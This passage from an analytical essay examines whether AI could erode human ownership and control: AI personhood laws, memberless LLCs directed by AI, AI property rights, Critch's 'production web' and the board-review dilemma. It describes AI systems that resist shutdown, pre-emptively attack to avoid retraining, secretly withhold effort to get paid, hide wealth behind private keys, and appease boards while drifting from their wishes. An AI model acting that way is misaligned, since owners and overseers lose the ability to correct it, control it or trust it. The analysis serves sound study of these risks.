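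Even with faithful AI, relative wealth might not stay as fixed as Rudolf expects. Talent is cheap to copy only if its owner allows it. A company with a much better model than anyone else could keep it private or charge a great deal for its use, and its shareholders would then grow richer relative to all other owners. The fortunes of heirs who spend less would also still grow faster than those of heirs who spend more.

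## Whether machines or ownerless organisations can hold wealth

People hold all wealth, however unequally, until something other than a person can own some. If an AI system designs a better mill today, the money belongs to whoever owns or rents the system. Unless that changes, Beren's AI industrialists cannot keep their first €18,000.

Legislators could let AI systems own property. Even without such a law, a company might carry on after its last human member has left, a foundation might outgrow firms that have to pay shareholders, and an AI system might keep money it does not legally own.

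### What American states have ruled out

A *legal person* can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Companies and cities are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills against AI personhood or AI consciousness since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

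Idaho acted first, in 2022, with one sentence that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and the natural environment. The Utah Legislature (2024) went further, forbidding public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. It defined personhood to include the rights of legal persons that are not individuals, such as companies, so a Utah court can't treat an AI system as a kind of company either. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes both laws as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the Utah law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

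The other two laws are weaker because they define "person" for use in statutes but don't expressly forbid anyone to grant an AI system rights. AI Frontiers lists North Dakota's as a ban, but Liebman reports that legislators removed the prohibition before they passed the bill in 2023, and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, in force as a public act since April 2026 according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

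More states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition to any of these bills. The bills' sponsors mostly want to defend a religious view of human beings, protect children or stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. They rarely aim to protect people's share of wealth, though a ban on AI ownership would help with that too.

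The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* deals with ownership most directly. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, from land to bank accounts. It would also attribute whatever an AI system produces to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager. A House committee held three hearings on the bill in autumn 2025, but *House Bill 469*, the Ohio House of Representatives' record of the bill, showed no further hearing by July 2026. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026.

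Even this bill leaves a gap, because the "person responsible" can be a corporation. If a corporation that no human owns operates the AI system, the corporation gets the earnings. AI Frontiers points out that the laws already in force don't prevent an AI system from running such a corporation. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban on legal personhood for AI because it conflicts with the legal personhood of corporations that AI operates.

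### Companies without members

In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how this might work in a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business. An LLC's owners are called *members*, and their operating agreement can set almost all the rules for how it runs.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
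3. She transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. She withdraws, under a clause that lets the company continue without her.

The company is still a legal person and owns its assets. The AI system owns nothing, but it decides what happens to the assets, and no human has a claim on them.

Many states have adopted a model statute that dissolves an LLC after ninety consecutive days without a member, which is an obvious obstacle to an ownerless LLC. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. He also suggests that two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so that neither is ever without one.

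Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on the regulation of AI, rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Critics of that reading have a good argument, since the model statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is hard to see whose agreement remains once the members have left. The law professor Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). States earn fees by registering companies, and a company registered in one state can usually do business in the others, so one permissive state might be enough.

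A cautious designer could avoid the dispute by paying someone €1,000 a year to remain a member in name only. But that person would have the legal power to dissolve the company and take its money, and the temptation to do so would grow as the company succeeded.

Whether or not Bayern is right about the law, somebody has to hand over the money in the third step and give up any claim to it in the fourth. The delivery firm's shareholders would gain nothing by doing this, and it would not speed up deliveries. People might still do it out of conviction or neglect. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, mentions an AI system built to serve a billionaire who then dies. The system might go on pursuing what it takes to be his wishes and resist attempts to shut it down. If his fortune sits in a company that the system directs, and his heirs have no claim on it, Bayern's fourth step has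 happened without anyone deciding to take it.

### Money without title

Some assets need no legal owner. Whoever knows the secret key to a bitcoin account can spend what is in it, so an AI system that kept a key to itself would control the bitcoin without legally owning it. *Smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer digital assets according to fixed rules, can also run without anyone in charge. *Married to the Wrong Idea*, from the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that opposes Ohio's bill, warns that the bill's ban on AI control of digital assets would threaten smart contracts.

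In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an American appeals court held that the government couldn't block certain smart contracts as somebody's property, because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. The contracts were part of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency comes from. But depositors still owned their deposits, so the ruling didn't create ownerless wealth.

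With a secret key, an AI system could rent computers and pay people to work for it. It couldn't register a house in its own name or sue a supplier who kept its deposit. It would need a human nominee to do those things, and the nominee could lawfully keep the property or money. If nominees, thieves and the police together took everything from one in twenty such systems each year, the systems' combined wealth would grow about 5 percentage points more slowly. A family that spends 2% of its wealth a year would easily grow its wealth faster. AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth whatever its legal status. That is true if nobody can take the money back, but then the AI's power protects its wealth, and market competition has little to do with the outcome.

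### Danish foundations

Ownerless organisations have long held large fortunes. A foundation has a board and a purpose, but no shareholders. A charitable trust is similar, except that trustees hold title to the assets and must use them for its purpose. The foundation that Carlsberg's founder created in 1876 still controls the brewery, and foundations also control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk.

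Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as others. Many economists would expect such companies to do badly, since nobody on a foundation's board grows rich if the company does well. Thomsen and three colleagues later found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies survive longer, replace their managers less often and borrow less than others.

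Thomsen also worked with Henry Hansmann, whose theory of competing forms of ownership allowed for firms without owners. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), they report that companies do better when the foundation that owns them keeps some distance, for instance by not filling the company's board with its own members. This resembles the finding that family firms did better under an outside chief executive.

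The comparison probably makes foundation ownership look better than it is, because founders usually give away firms that have already succeeded. The firms' long survival may also reflect a reluctance to sell or close them rather than faster growth than their competitors. Still, these firms compete in world markets for beer, insulin and shipping. They show that a large firm can do well for generations without personal owners, but not that competition drives personal owners out.

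People still control these firms. Human boards run the foundations under Danish public supervision, and the money goes to causes such as research and art. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 likewise gave its non-profit foundation a stake of about 26% in the company. No person owns that stake, though people decide what to do with it. If AI systems took over the boards' decisions, they would control wealth that already has no human owner.

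### A firm that never pays its owners

Foundations could have one advantage in competition, because nobody needs to live on their dividends. Suppose two delivery firms both earn 20% a year on their capital. People own the first and take out 2 percentage points a year, so it grows at 18%. A foundation owns the second and takes out nothing, so it grows at 20%. By the log-odds formula, the second firm needs 230 years (4.6/0.02) to go from 1% of the market to half.

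By then the first firm would be about a billion billion times its present size. No parcel business can grow that much, so the example mainly shows that a payout of 2 points matters little compared with everything else that happens to a firm over two centuries. If the owners took out 10 points, the same change would take 46 years.

A payout slows a firm's growth only if the firm has a good use for the money. If the city needs just enough new vans for both firms to grow by 15%, the foundation's firm has 5 points left over, which it must put in the bank or spend on vans nobody needs. The other firm's shareholders can invest their payout elsewhere. Part of the money a firm pays out therefore remains human wealth, even when the firm loses market share.

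Outside capital can reverse the result. A share is worth what its holder can eventually get out of it, so no sensible investor would buy shares in a firm that could never pay anything through dividends, buybacks or a sale. If the first firm sells new shares worth 5% of its capital each year, it grows at 23% a year despite the payout. The foundation's firm, whose growth rate is then 3 percentage points lower, falls from half the market to 1% in about 153 years.

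Investors need a claim on the firm, but they can wait a long time for the cash. Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment company, paid no dividend for more than half a century after 1967, and its shares were still in demand because shareholders owned everything it kept. An ownerless firm can also borrow, since lenders need only interest, but they want the firm to have enough capital to absorb losses. Danish foundations have often compromised by selling shares in their firms while keeping most of the votes. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk holds a little over a quarter of the capital and about three quarters of the votes. Novo Nordisk could raise money from outsiders because it pays dividends, and other shareholders therefore own most of it.

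The law can remove the advantage as well. The United States requires most private grant-making foundations to give away about 5% of their investment assets each year, and generally prevents them from owning more than a fifth of a business. If both earn the same return, a foundation that gives away 5% of its wealth each year accumulates less than a family that spends 2%. But these rules are a political choice, and Denmark has chosen differently. Competition by itself favours ownerless firms only where they still have good investments to make, need little outside capital and waste less than human owners would spend.

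### The case for AI property rights

Some writers think AI systems should be allowed to own property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. People would have reason to switch off or retrain such a system, so it would have reason to attack first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if they left each other alone, but neither could trust the other to do so.

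One proposed remedy for conflict between people and AI systems is to let the systems own property, make contracts and sue over breaches. Trade would then give both sides something to lose. Suppose an AI system could earn €100 a year indefinitely for its own purposes. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth €2,000 today. If an attack has a 50% chance of winning the system €3,000 and otherwise leaves it with nothing, the attack is worth only €1,500 on average, so the system does better by trading. Without property rights it can't keep the €100, so the attack is its best option. People also gain from trade, which gives them a reason not to shut the system down.

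But if the chance of a successful attack rises to 80%, the attack is worth €2,400 and trade no longer prevents it. AI property rights are therefore most useful as a safeguard while AI systems are still too weak to win, but the property they accumulate during this time could later pay for the means to win. AI Frontiers says an AI system with assets would have something to lose by breaking the law, but warns that AI systems could also use ownership to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. It suggests that legislators could ban AI access to specific things, such as bank accounts or the stock market, and leave the wider question open.

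Barnett agrees that legal freedoms would give AI systems a reason to integrate peacefully, and he also defends these freedoms on moral grounds. We let children grow up, own property and become more powerful than their parents, and he sees no reason to deny this to an equally sophisticated mind just because it runs on a computer. He expects that people's share of wealth and power could become very small, and thinks this acceptable if it happens without violence or impoverishment. His view of the economics is close to Beren's, and he borrows Beren's comparison with the landed aristocracy. They differ mainly about how bad the outcome would be.

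AI systems with their own goals could also create competitive pressure for AI ownership, which Tom Davidson doesn't see. Suppose the delivery firm's AI manager earns its shareholders €100,000 a year while secretly holding back effort, and would earn €120,000 if it could keep a tenth. The shareholders would then receive €108,000, so they gain by paying the manager. Firms that pay will outgrow firms that don't, provided the law lets the manager keep the money. A faithful manager would earn the full €120,000 without being paid, so competition favours AI ownership only where people can't make AI systems faithful.

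### What an AI worker could save

If AI systems could own what they earn, their wealth would at first depend on their pay. Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this pay may fall to subsistence level, which for an AI system is the cost of running it.

An AI dispatcher that earns €8,000 a year and rents its server for €5,000 has €3,000 left over, but competition prevents it from saving any of this. If more servers can be built, people build them and run copies of the dispatcher, which undercut one another until the wage falls to €5,000 and customers get the benefit. If chips are too scarce to build more servers, the copies bid up the rent on existing ones until it reaches €8,000, which goes to the servers' owners.

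This argument is strong as long as anyone can copy an AI worker. Barnett thinks AI wages could start well above subsistence, because labour is scarce compared with capital today and AI systems would take time to fill the gap. Regulations that made new AI systems costly to create might keep their wages high for longer. An AI system that owned itself could also refuse to let others copy it. If it had a rare skill, it could then charge for that skill as a human specialist does. Giving AI systems rights over their own copies may therefore increase their wealth more than paying them a wage.

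Davidson's second defence is to tax AI wages and give the proceeds to people. Suppose people pay AI workers 1% of human wealth each year on top of the AIs' running costs, and the AI workers save all of it and earn the same return as everyone else. The human share of wealth then falls by 1% a year and halves after 69 years. A 60% tax on these surplus wages slows the fall to 0.4% a year, so the human share takes 173 years to halve.

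A wage tax only delays the decline, because savings that have already escaped it keep growing. A yearly tax on the savings themselves can stop it. Let *p* be the fraction of human wealth that passes to AI workers each year after the wage tax, and *w* the yearly tax on AI savings, with the proceeds again going to people. The AI share of wealth rises until the two flows are equal, at

*p*/(*p* + *w*)

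With *p* at 0.4% and *w* at 2%, AI systems never own more than about 17% of all wealth. Spending 2% of their savings a year on things people sell would have the same effect as the tax.

Collecting these taxes could be difficult. An AI worker can move to a data centre abroad much faster than a person can emigrate. Governments could still tax its wages by charging the customer who pays for the work, much as they collect value-added tax on imported services. They would find it harder to tax savings held by a foreign company or protected by a cryptographic key that only the AI system has.

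## How competition can empty ownership of control

Laws and taxes that stop machines from accumulating wealth protect people's legal ownership, but they don't help a shareholder whose instructions no longer affect what her company does. The delivery firm's forty retired owners could keep every share and collect their dividends, yet have no influence on the firm. Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario describes how competition might leave the owners of a whole economy in this position.

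### The production web

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and firms that still rely on human decisions fall behind. The automated firms negotiate faster and more inventively, and increasingly trade with one another. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and robotics can supply all its own needs, and its last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

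For a while people live well. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because American competition law focuses mostly on harm to consumers. Auditors learn little, since the companies have stopped using human-run banks. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the machines slowly use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

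In one of Critch's retellings of the story, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, but the ending is the same. He calls such a process *robust* because it continues when someone drops out, and *agent-agnostic* because it hardly matters who takes which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch concludes that fixing a single company's AI would not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

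Exactly when shareholders lose their influence isn't specified in the story, but Critch described that step when Paul Christiano questioned him. At first, the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. Then the directors notice that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the chief executive to act without consulting them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

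### A game between two boards

Suppose the delivery firm has one rival, and each earns €100,000 a year while both boards review their AI managers' plans. Reviewing slows a firm's responses to tenders. If only one board stops reviewing, its firm takes tenders from the other worth €40,000 in profit. But an unreviewed manager makes choices its board would have rejected, such as dropping a village from its delivery route, and each board would pay €25,000 a year to avoid them. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first board, then to the second.

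| | Second board reviews | Second board stops |
|---|---|---|
| First board reviews | €100,000, €100,000 | €60,000, €115,000 |
| First board stops | €115,000, €60,000 | €75,000, €75,000 |

Critch's boards are in a prisoner's dilemma. The first board is €15,000 better off if it stops reviewing, whatever the second does. The second is in the same position, so both stop, and each ends up €25,000 worse off than if both had kept reviewing.

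Let *g* be the profit that a firm takes from its rival by being the only one to stop, and *d* the damage an unreviewed manager does, as its own board values it. The dilemma arises whenever

0 < *d* < *g*

If *d* is above €40,000, a board keeps its reviews even when its rival has none. If *d* is zero, both boards can drop their reviews and lose nothing. Critch's story applies only when the damage is between these limits, large enough for the boards to regret but small enough for each to accept for the sake of speed.

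Boards may also underestimate *d*. They leave out harm to outsiders, such as the parents at a school that the vans speed past. A board that has stopped looking at its manager's decisions also has few ways to find out what harm those decisions do.

### Christiano and Critch on faithfulness

In effect, Christiano answers that *d* would be close to zero if the manager were faithful. He thought that a chief executive that keeps its board content from one decision to the next, while moving further and further from what the board really wants, is not on the board's side, just as someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check on him every day is not on yours. He considered the production web dangerous exactly to the extent that its managers are unfaithful, because unfaithful systems know they could do much better for their owners and don't care. He also found it odd to say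 that such firms maximise profit, since their shareholders end up with none.

Critch replied that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to one as if it were one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision preserves 99.99% of the match between what a firm does and what its owners want, 90% of the match is left after 1,000 decisions, 37% after 10,000, and almost none after 100,000. A board that fully restored the match every 1,000 decisions would keep it from falling below 90%.

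This calculation assumes that errors accumulate. A manager that wanted to serve its owners would look for its own mistakes and could correct them before they added up. Critch doubted that many nearly faithful systems would correct themselves like this.

Some of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. If a faithful delegate is one that doesn't need checking, Critch's chief executive was never faithful. But the board may still be unable to get a faithful one that works as fast as its rival's. Christiano has to assume that developers can build such a manager without making it much slower. Critch has to assume that they can't, or that boards will accept a less faithful one. Christiano partly agreed that boards would do this, since he expected many users to be reasonably happy with unfaithful systems that appear to do a good job. He therefore didn't trust commercial incentives to make AI safe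 enough.

According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of their interview, David Duvenaud thinks competition leads to a race to the bottom even if everyone's own AI is perfectly faithful. In the board game, perfect faithfulness makes *d* zero, so the race would need another cause, which might be owners making choices they regret. One critic of Tom Davidson's notes imagined people accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterward and do as it pleases. If enough people accept, the rest have to do the same to keep up. That danger is real, but the owners would be giving up control knowingly rather than losing it to a manager they no longer understand.

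### Could the boards agree to keep checking?

In the same exchange, Carl Shulman argued that a few powerful governments could stop the race. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These countries had an even larger share of AI and computing. Such governments already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than the survival of their citizens. Shulman thought they were few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to give up some growth and still stay ahead of everyone else. He added that this could change if AI let small countries or firms match them.

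For the two delivery firms, a fine of €20,000 a year for stopping the board's reviews would be enough to keep them going, because each board gains only €15,000 by stopping. The inspector would have to distinguish a real review from a director who approves everything after a minute. The same difficulty arises with the human transport managers that EU law requires.

The boards might also manage without a government, because they face the same choice every year. Suppose each board keeps reviewing as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other stops. A board that breaks this arrangement gains €15,000 in the first year and loses €25,000 in every later year. It comes out ahead only if it values a euro of next year's profit at less than 37.5 cents today. Davidson uses similar reasoning in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which expects the heads of a few governments and AI companies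 to face a repeated dilemma of this kind, with honest AI advisers to help them.

Such an arrangement works only if each board can see whether the other is still reviewing, and each firm can survive a year of the other cheating. Competition law is another obstacle, as Critch noted, because companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking it.

Davidson also made the best case he could against his own view. Hundreds of people, including executives, officials and owners, might have to agree, and some of them might believe it right to carry on. Before trusting a promise made by another country's AI, a government would want its own AI to inspect that AI's code and training data. But the other country would refuse, because nobody had verified the inspecting AI either and it might spy. Davidson found this scenario coherent but still thought it unlikely.

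Shulman has to assume that governments get honest warnings in time and act on them, while Critch has to assume that rivals fail to reach a deal even when all of them would gain from it. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures to give up control over their technology would end in human extinction this century. Shulman thought the production web would be very hard to bring about unless AI systems were badly unfaithful to both companies and governments.

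### The cost of an occasional review

This matters only if reviews slow a firm enough for it to lose out to competitors. The delay formula for workers, *m* + *h*/*k*, also applies to owners, but with different numbers. Suppose each step takes one second, and every machine stops for a day after every million steps while the owners review what has happened. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average step takes 1.0864 seconds, which is less than 9% longer. The dispatcher who spent ten minutes on every hundred steps made the average step take seven times as long.

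A million steps at this speed take eleven and a half days, so the owners meet about 29 times a year. If growth slows in proportion to the time spent in meetings, a firm that would have grown at 10% a year grows at 9.2%. A rival without reviews would need roughly 600 years to go from 1% of the market to half. Even if both firms could grow at about 100% a year, the rival would need more than fifty years. Quarterly meetings would take up about 1% of the firm's working time, or none if the machines keep running during them.

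So if a board's reviews cost it €40,000 in lost tenders, it is probably approving decisions it could leave to the manager. It could stop approving them and still meet every quarter to decide whether to keep the manager. Competition puts great pressure on owners to stop managing, but very little to stop holding occasional reviews.

This is reassuring only if a day is long enough for the owners to review the decisions. A person who needs one minute to follow a decision can check a thousand of the million in about 17 hours, but checking them all would take eight working years. If the machines had to wait a year while the owners learned the business, they would work at about a thirtieth of their normal speed. No firm could afford that, so the owners would have to rely on summaries from the manager or from another AI system. Faster machines make review harder. If each decision takes a tenth of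 a second, a review every eleven and a half days takes up no more of the machines' time than before, but they now make ten million decisions between reviews.

A participant in the 2021 exchange suspected that Christiano and Critch really disagreed about how hard checks will become. On that reading, Christiano expects checks to become much harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still be too slow for the market. If so, the arithmetic counts against Critch, because skipping an easy check saves too little for competition to remove it. The danger is greater in Christiano's case, because owners could keep meeting on schedule without learning anything from the meetings.

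Harm can also happen between reviews. If one decision in ten million does permanent damage, such as signing away the depot, there is about a one in ten chance of at least one such decision before the next review, and a more than 90% chance over a year. The owners will find out within two weeks but can't undo it. They could demand to approve irreversible decisions in advance, and if only one decision in a million is irreversible, this takes no more work than the routine review. But some harm doesn't come from any single decision. In the production web, thousands of contracts together make people dependent on the machines, though no single contract does.

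Gradual drift sets a similar limit. If errors accumulate in the way Critch fears, then for 90% of the match with the owners' wishes to survive a million decisions, each decision can lose at most about a ten-millionth of it. His example, in which each decision preserves 0.9999 of the match, loses about a thousand times that much.

In a 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant imagined two teams, each made up of people and AI, in a contest where only the more powerful team survives the week. The first team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the second asks for the same thing but insists that its people stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

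Another replied that a faithful AI could pursue power just as hard for the second team and let its people decide later how to use that power, so the team would still win almost half the time. If the AI isn't faithful yet, the team might spend a month trying to make it so, with a 50% chance of success. If the team was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it would still be ahead after the delay in a third of cases, and would win with a faithful AI in a sixth of cases.

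That heavy loss depends on the winner taking everything. In an ordinary market growing 30% a year, a month's delay leaves a firm a little over 2% smaller than its rival, and that percentage doesn't increase over time. If the precautions slow the firm's growth every year, the gap keeps widening. The two participants disagreed mainly about which of these cases is more realistic.

### What managers know and owners don't

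Beren's fifth argument for expecting humans to lose their position is that investors control very little even now. Managers know the business and the people in it, and they give it all their attention. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. He thinks ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses. AI managers would leave investors with even less control because they would coordinate better, work faster and run new kinds of business that hardly any investor understands. He thinks people could lose control irreversibly in practice long before they stop being the majority owners.

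Small shareholders have a good reason to stay ignorant. Suppose one of the forty retired owners could find €20,000 of waste by spending thirty hours on the accounts. If she values her time at €30 an hour, the work costs her €900, but her fortieth of the saving is only €500. So she leaves the accounts alone, even though the forty together would gain far more than €900. Someone who owned half the firm would do the work, because their share of the saving would be €10,000.

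If 40 owners share an AI reviewer that costs €1,000 a year, each pays only €25, but they have to trust the reviewer. If their AI manager overlooks a tenth of all problems and the reviewer independently overlooks a tenth, only 1% of problems escape both. But if the reviewer is a copy of the manager, it may overlook the same tenth, and then the review catches nothing the manager missed. Owners therefore need reviewers that make different mistakes from their managers, which is difficult if one supplier makes the best AI.

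Shareholders have often known little about their companies, and most still get paid. They can sue, outside auditors check the accounts, and an investor who sees that a company is badly run can buy it and fire its managers. An AI manager doesn't abolish these protections, but each one depends on someone outside the company understanding what it is doing, so Beren's argument gets stronger as outsiders understand less.

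### The British crown

In the discussion below Davidson's notes, Kulveit compared future owners to the British monarch. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, and today they work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Early kings had a large say in these duties and could spend the money, but the present king has practically no say in the duties or how the money is spent.

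Another participant objected that kings had not lost their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed, and a century later the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking over some countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is much closer to the usual idea of an AI takeover.

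The objection is convincing for the seventeenth century but explains less of what came later. In 1760, three decades before the French Revolution, George III handed the income from the Crown's lands to Parliament in exchange for £800,000 a year. The monarch still legally owns the lands but doesn't control them. Commissioners run them, the monarch can't sell them, and his income depends on what Parliament agrees to pay.

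The same participant acknowledged that persuasion also played a part. The most gifted writers were mostly commoners, and kings and nobles who read them sometimes came to agree that the people should have more power. AI systems that write most of what people read might similarly persuade owners to give up their rights. But neither persuasion nor rebellion has much to do with competition between firms. The history of the crown is therefore good evidence that title can survive for centuries after control is lost, but it gives little reason to think that market competition would cause owners to lose control.

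### How investors vote

Shareholders exercise most of their formal power by voting at annual meetings, and many have already automated this. Large investors buy voting recommendations from advisory firms, and some follow them without looking at the individual questions. *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) found that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on one adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using such advisers for American votes. Instead, an in-house AI system would analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to the firm's fund managers.

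Competition between funds encourages this. Suppose a fund owns 5% of a company and spends €1 million on research that makes the company worth €10 million more. Its clients pay for the research but gain only €500,000, so they lose money. A rival fund with the same stake gains €500,000 without paying for research, and can charge lower fees. Here competition acts against attentive owners, or at least against the funds that vote for them.

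But shareholders can still exercise control when a vote matters. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil and won three seats on its board against management's wishes, because large index funds supported it. Investors who have automated their votes can take them back as long as somebody notices a reason to. The ExxonMobil campaign needed people who understood the oil business well enough to argue with the company's managers.

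### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic is a clear example of a company loosening its own checks because of competition. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A board would be making a similar choice if it stopped reviewing decisions because its competitors' boards had stopped.

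A serious accident could reverse this pressure. Lawsuits, regulators and angry customers would raise *d*, and once *d* exceeds *g*, a board will slow down regardless of what its rivals do. In the production web, boards get no such warning until late in the story, because the goods keep arriving and each decision looks acceptable. A board that would stop dangerous work after an accident might therefore still allow a gradual loss of control.

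Some owners can still replace the people who make such decisions. OpenAI's non-profit foundation, for example, has the right to appoint the company's board. The company's other owners, including employees and outside investors, hold valuable shares but do not have this right.

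## What competition between states does to citizens

Citizens, like shareholders, delegate most decisions and keep the right to replace their delegates. But votes differ from shares in two ways that should help people who have lost their wages. A retired shareholder who runs out of money may have to sell her part of the delivery firm, while nobody can lawfully buy her vote. Each citizen also has one vote, however little they own, so ninety-nine poor villagers can outvote a rich one and tax him.

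The law also does not make the right to vote depend on having work, although it once nearly did. Until 1918, British men who had recently received poor relief could not vote. If machines had taken over the work and the state supported everyone, reviving that rule would disqualify every voter.

Shareholders have one protection that voters lack. A bidder who wants a firm normally has to pay its owners, but a government that abolishes elections pays voters nothing. What has stopped governments from doing this, and would it still stop them if they no longer needed people's work?

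### Why governments needed their citizens

David Duvenaud thinks competition between states gave people the vote. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that countries which educated their people and gave them political power built stronger economies and better armies. In his view, Western governments have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. He expects the same competition to work against citizens once machines do the producing and fighting.

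Drago and Laine (2025) write in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or who can threaten their hold on power. Suppose a city spends €1 million a year on schools, which raises its residents' wages by €5 million, and taxes wages at 30%. The city gets back €1.5 million, so even a council that cared only about revenue would keep the schools open. If machines do all the work, schooling adds nothing to wages, and the council's only remaining reason to keep the schools open is the parents' votes.

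Kulveit and colleagues add that governments have needed citizens' willing cooperation as well as soldiers, because no state could collect its taxes if it had to force everyone to pay. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and which became democracies two generations later.

Duvenaud thinks citizens without jobs could become a liability to the state. A state can put up with people blocking roads when most of them have to be at work in the morning. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks the government would have to restrict protest or collapse. People would also compete for shares of the same public budget, so one group's gain could be another's loss. Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people with so much free time, and AI to help them organise, sound more powerful than before. Duvenaud agreed,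 and said governments would crack down for that reason.

He expects elections to continue, but he thinks competition will limit what the winning party can do. As a precedent, he says that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Switzerland did hold two votes on nuclear arms, in 1962 and 1963, though voters sided with the government both times.

### What oil does to democracy

No state has ever managed without workers, but some governments rely largely on revenue from oil, which takes few people to pump. Political scientists call these *rentier states*. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether its oil exports relative to the size of its economy predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership, and the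 country's earlier score.

A country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower as a result. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them. Oil also did less harm in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that finds $10 billion worth of oil a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

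Ross also tested whether oil harms democracy by letting governments avoid taxing people, and so avoid answering to them. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes were more democratic. But controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so most of the effect must have arisen in other ways or not been caused by oil at all.

There is reason to suspect the latter. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so we can learn little about the effect of its oil by comparing it with Denmark. In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for each country's permanent characteristics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this approach much further in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over time using data going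 back to 1800. They found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made a country less democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross then reworked the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. They argue this is because the governments of developing countries only gained control of the oil income in the 1970s. This supports Drago and Laine's argument, because it suggests that oil harms democracy when the money goes straight to the government.

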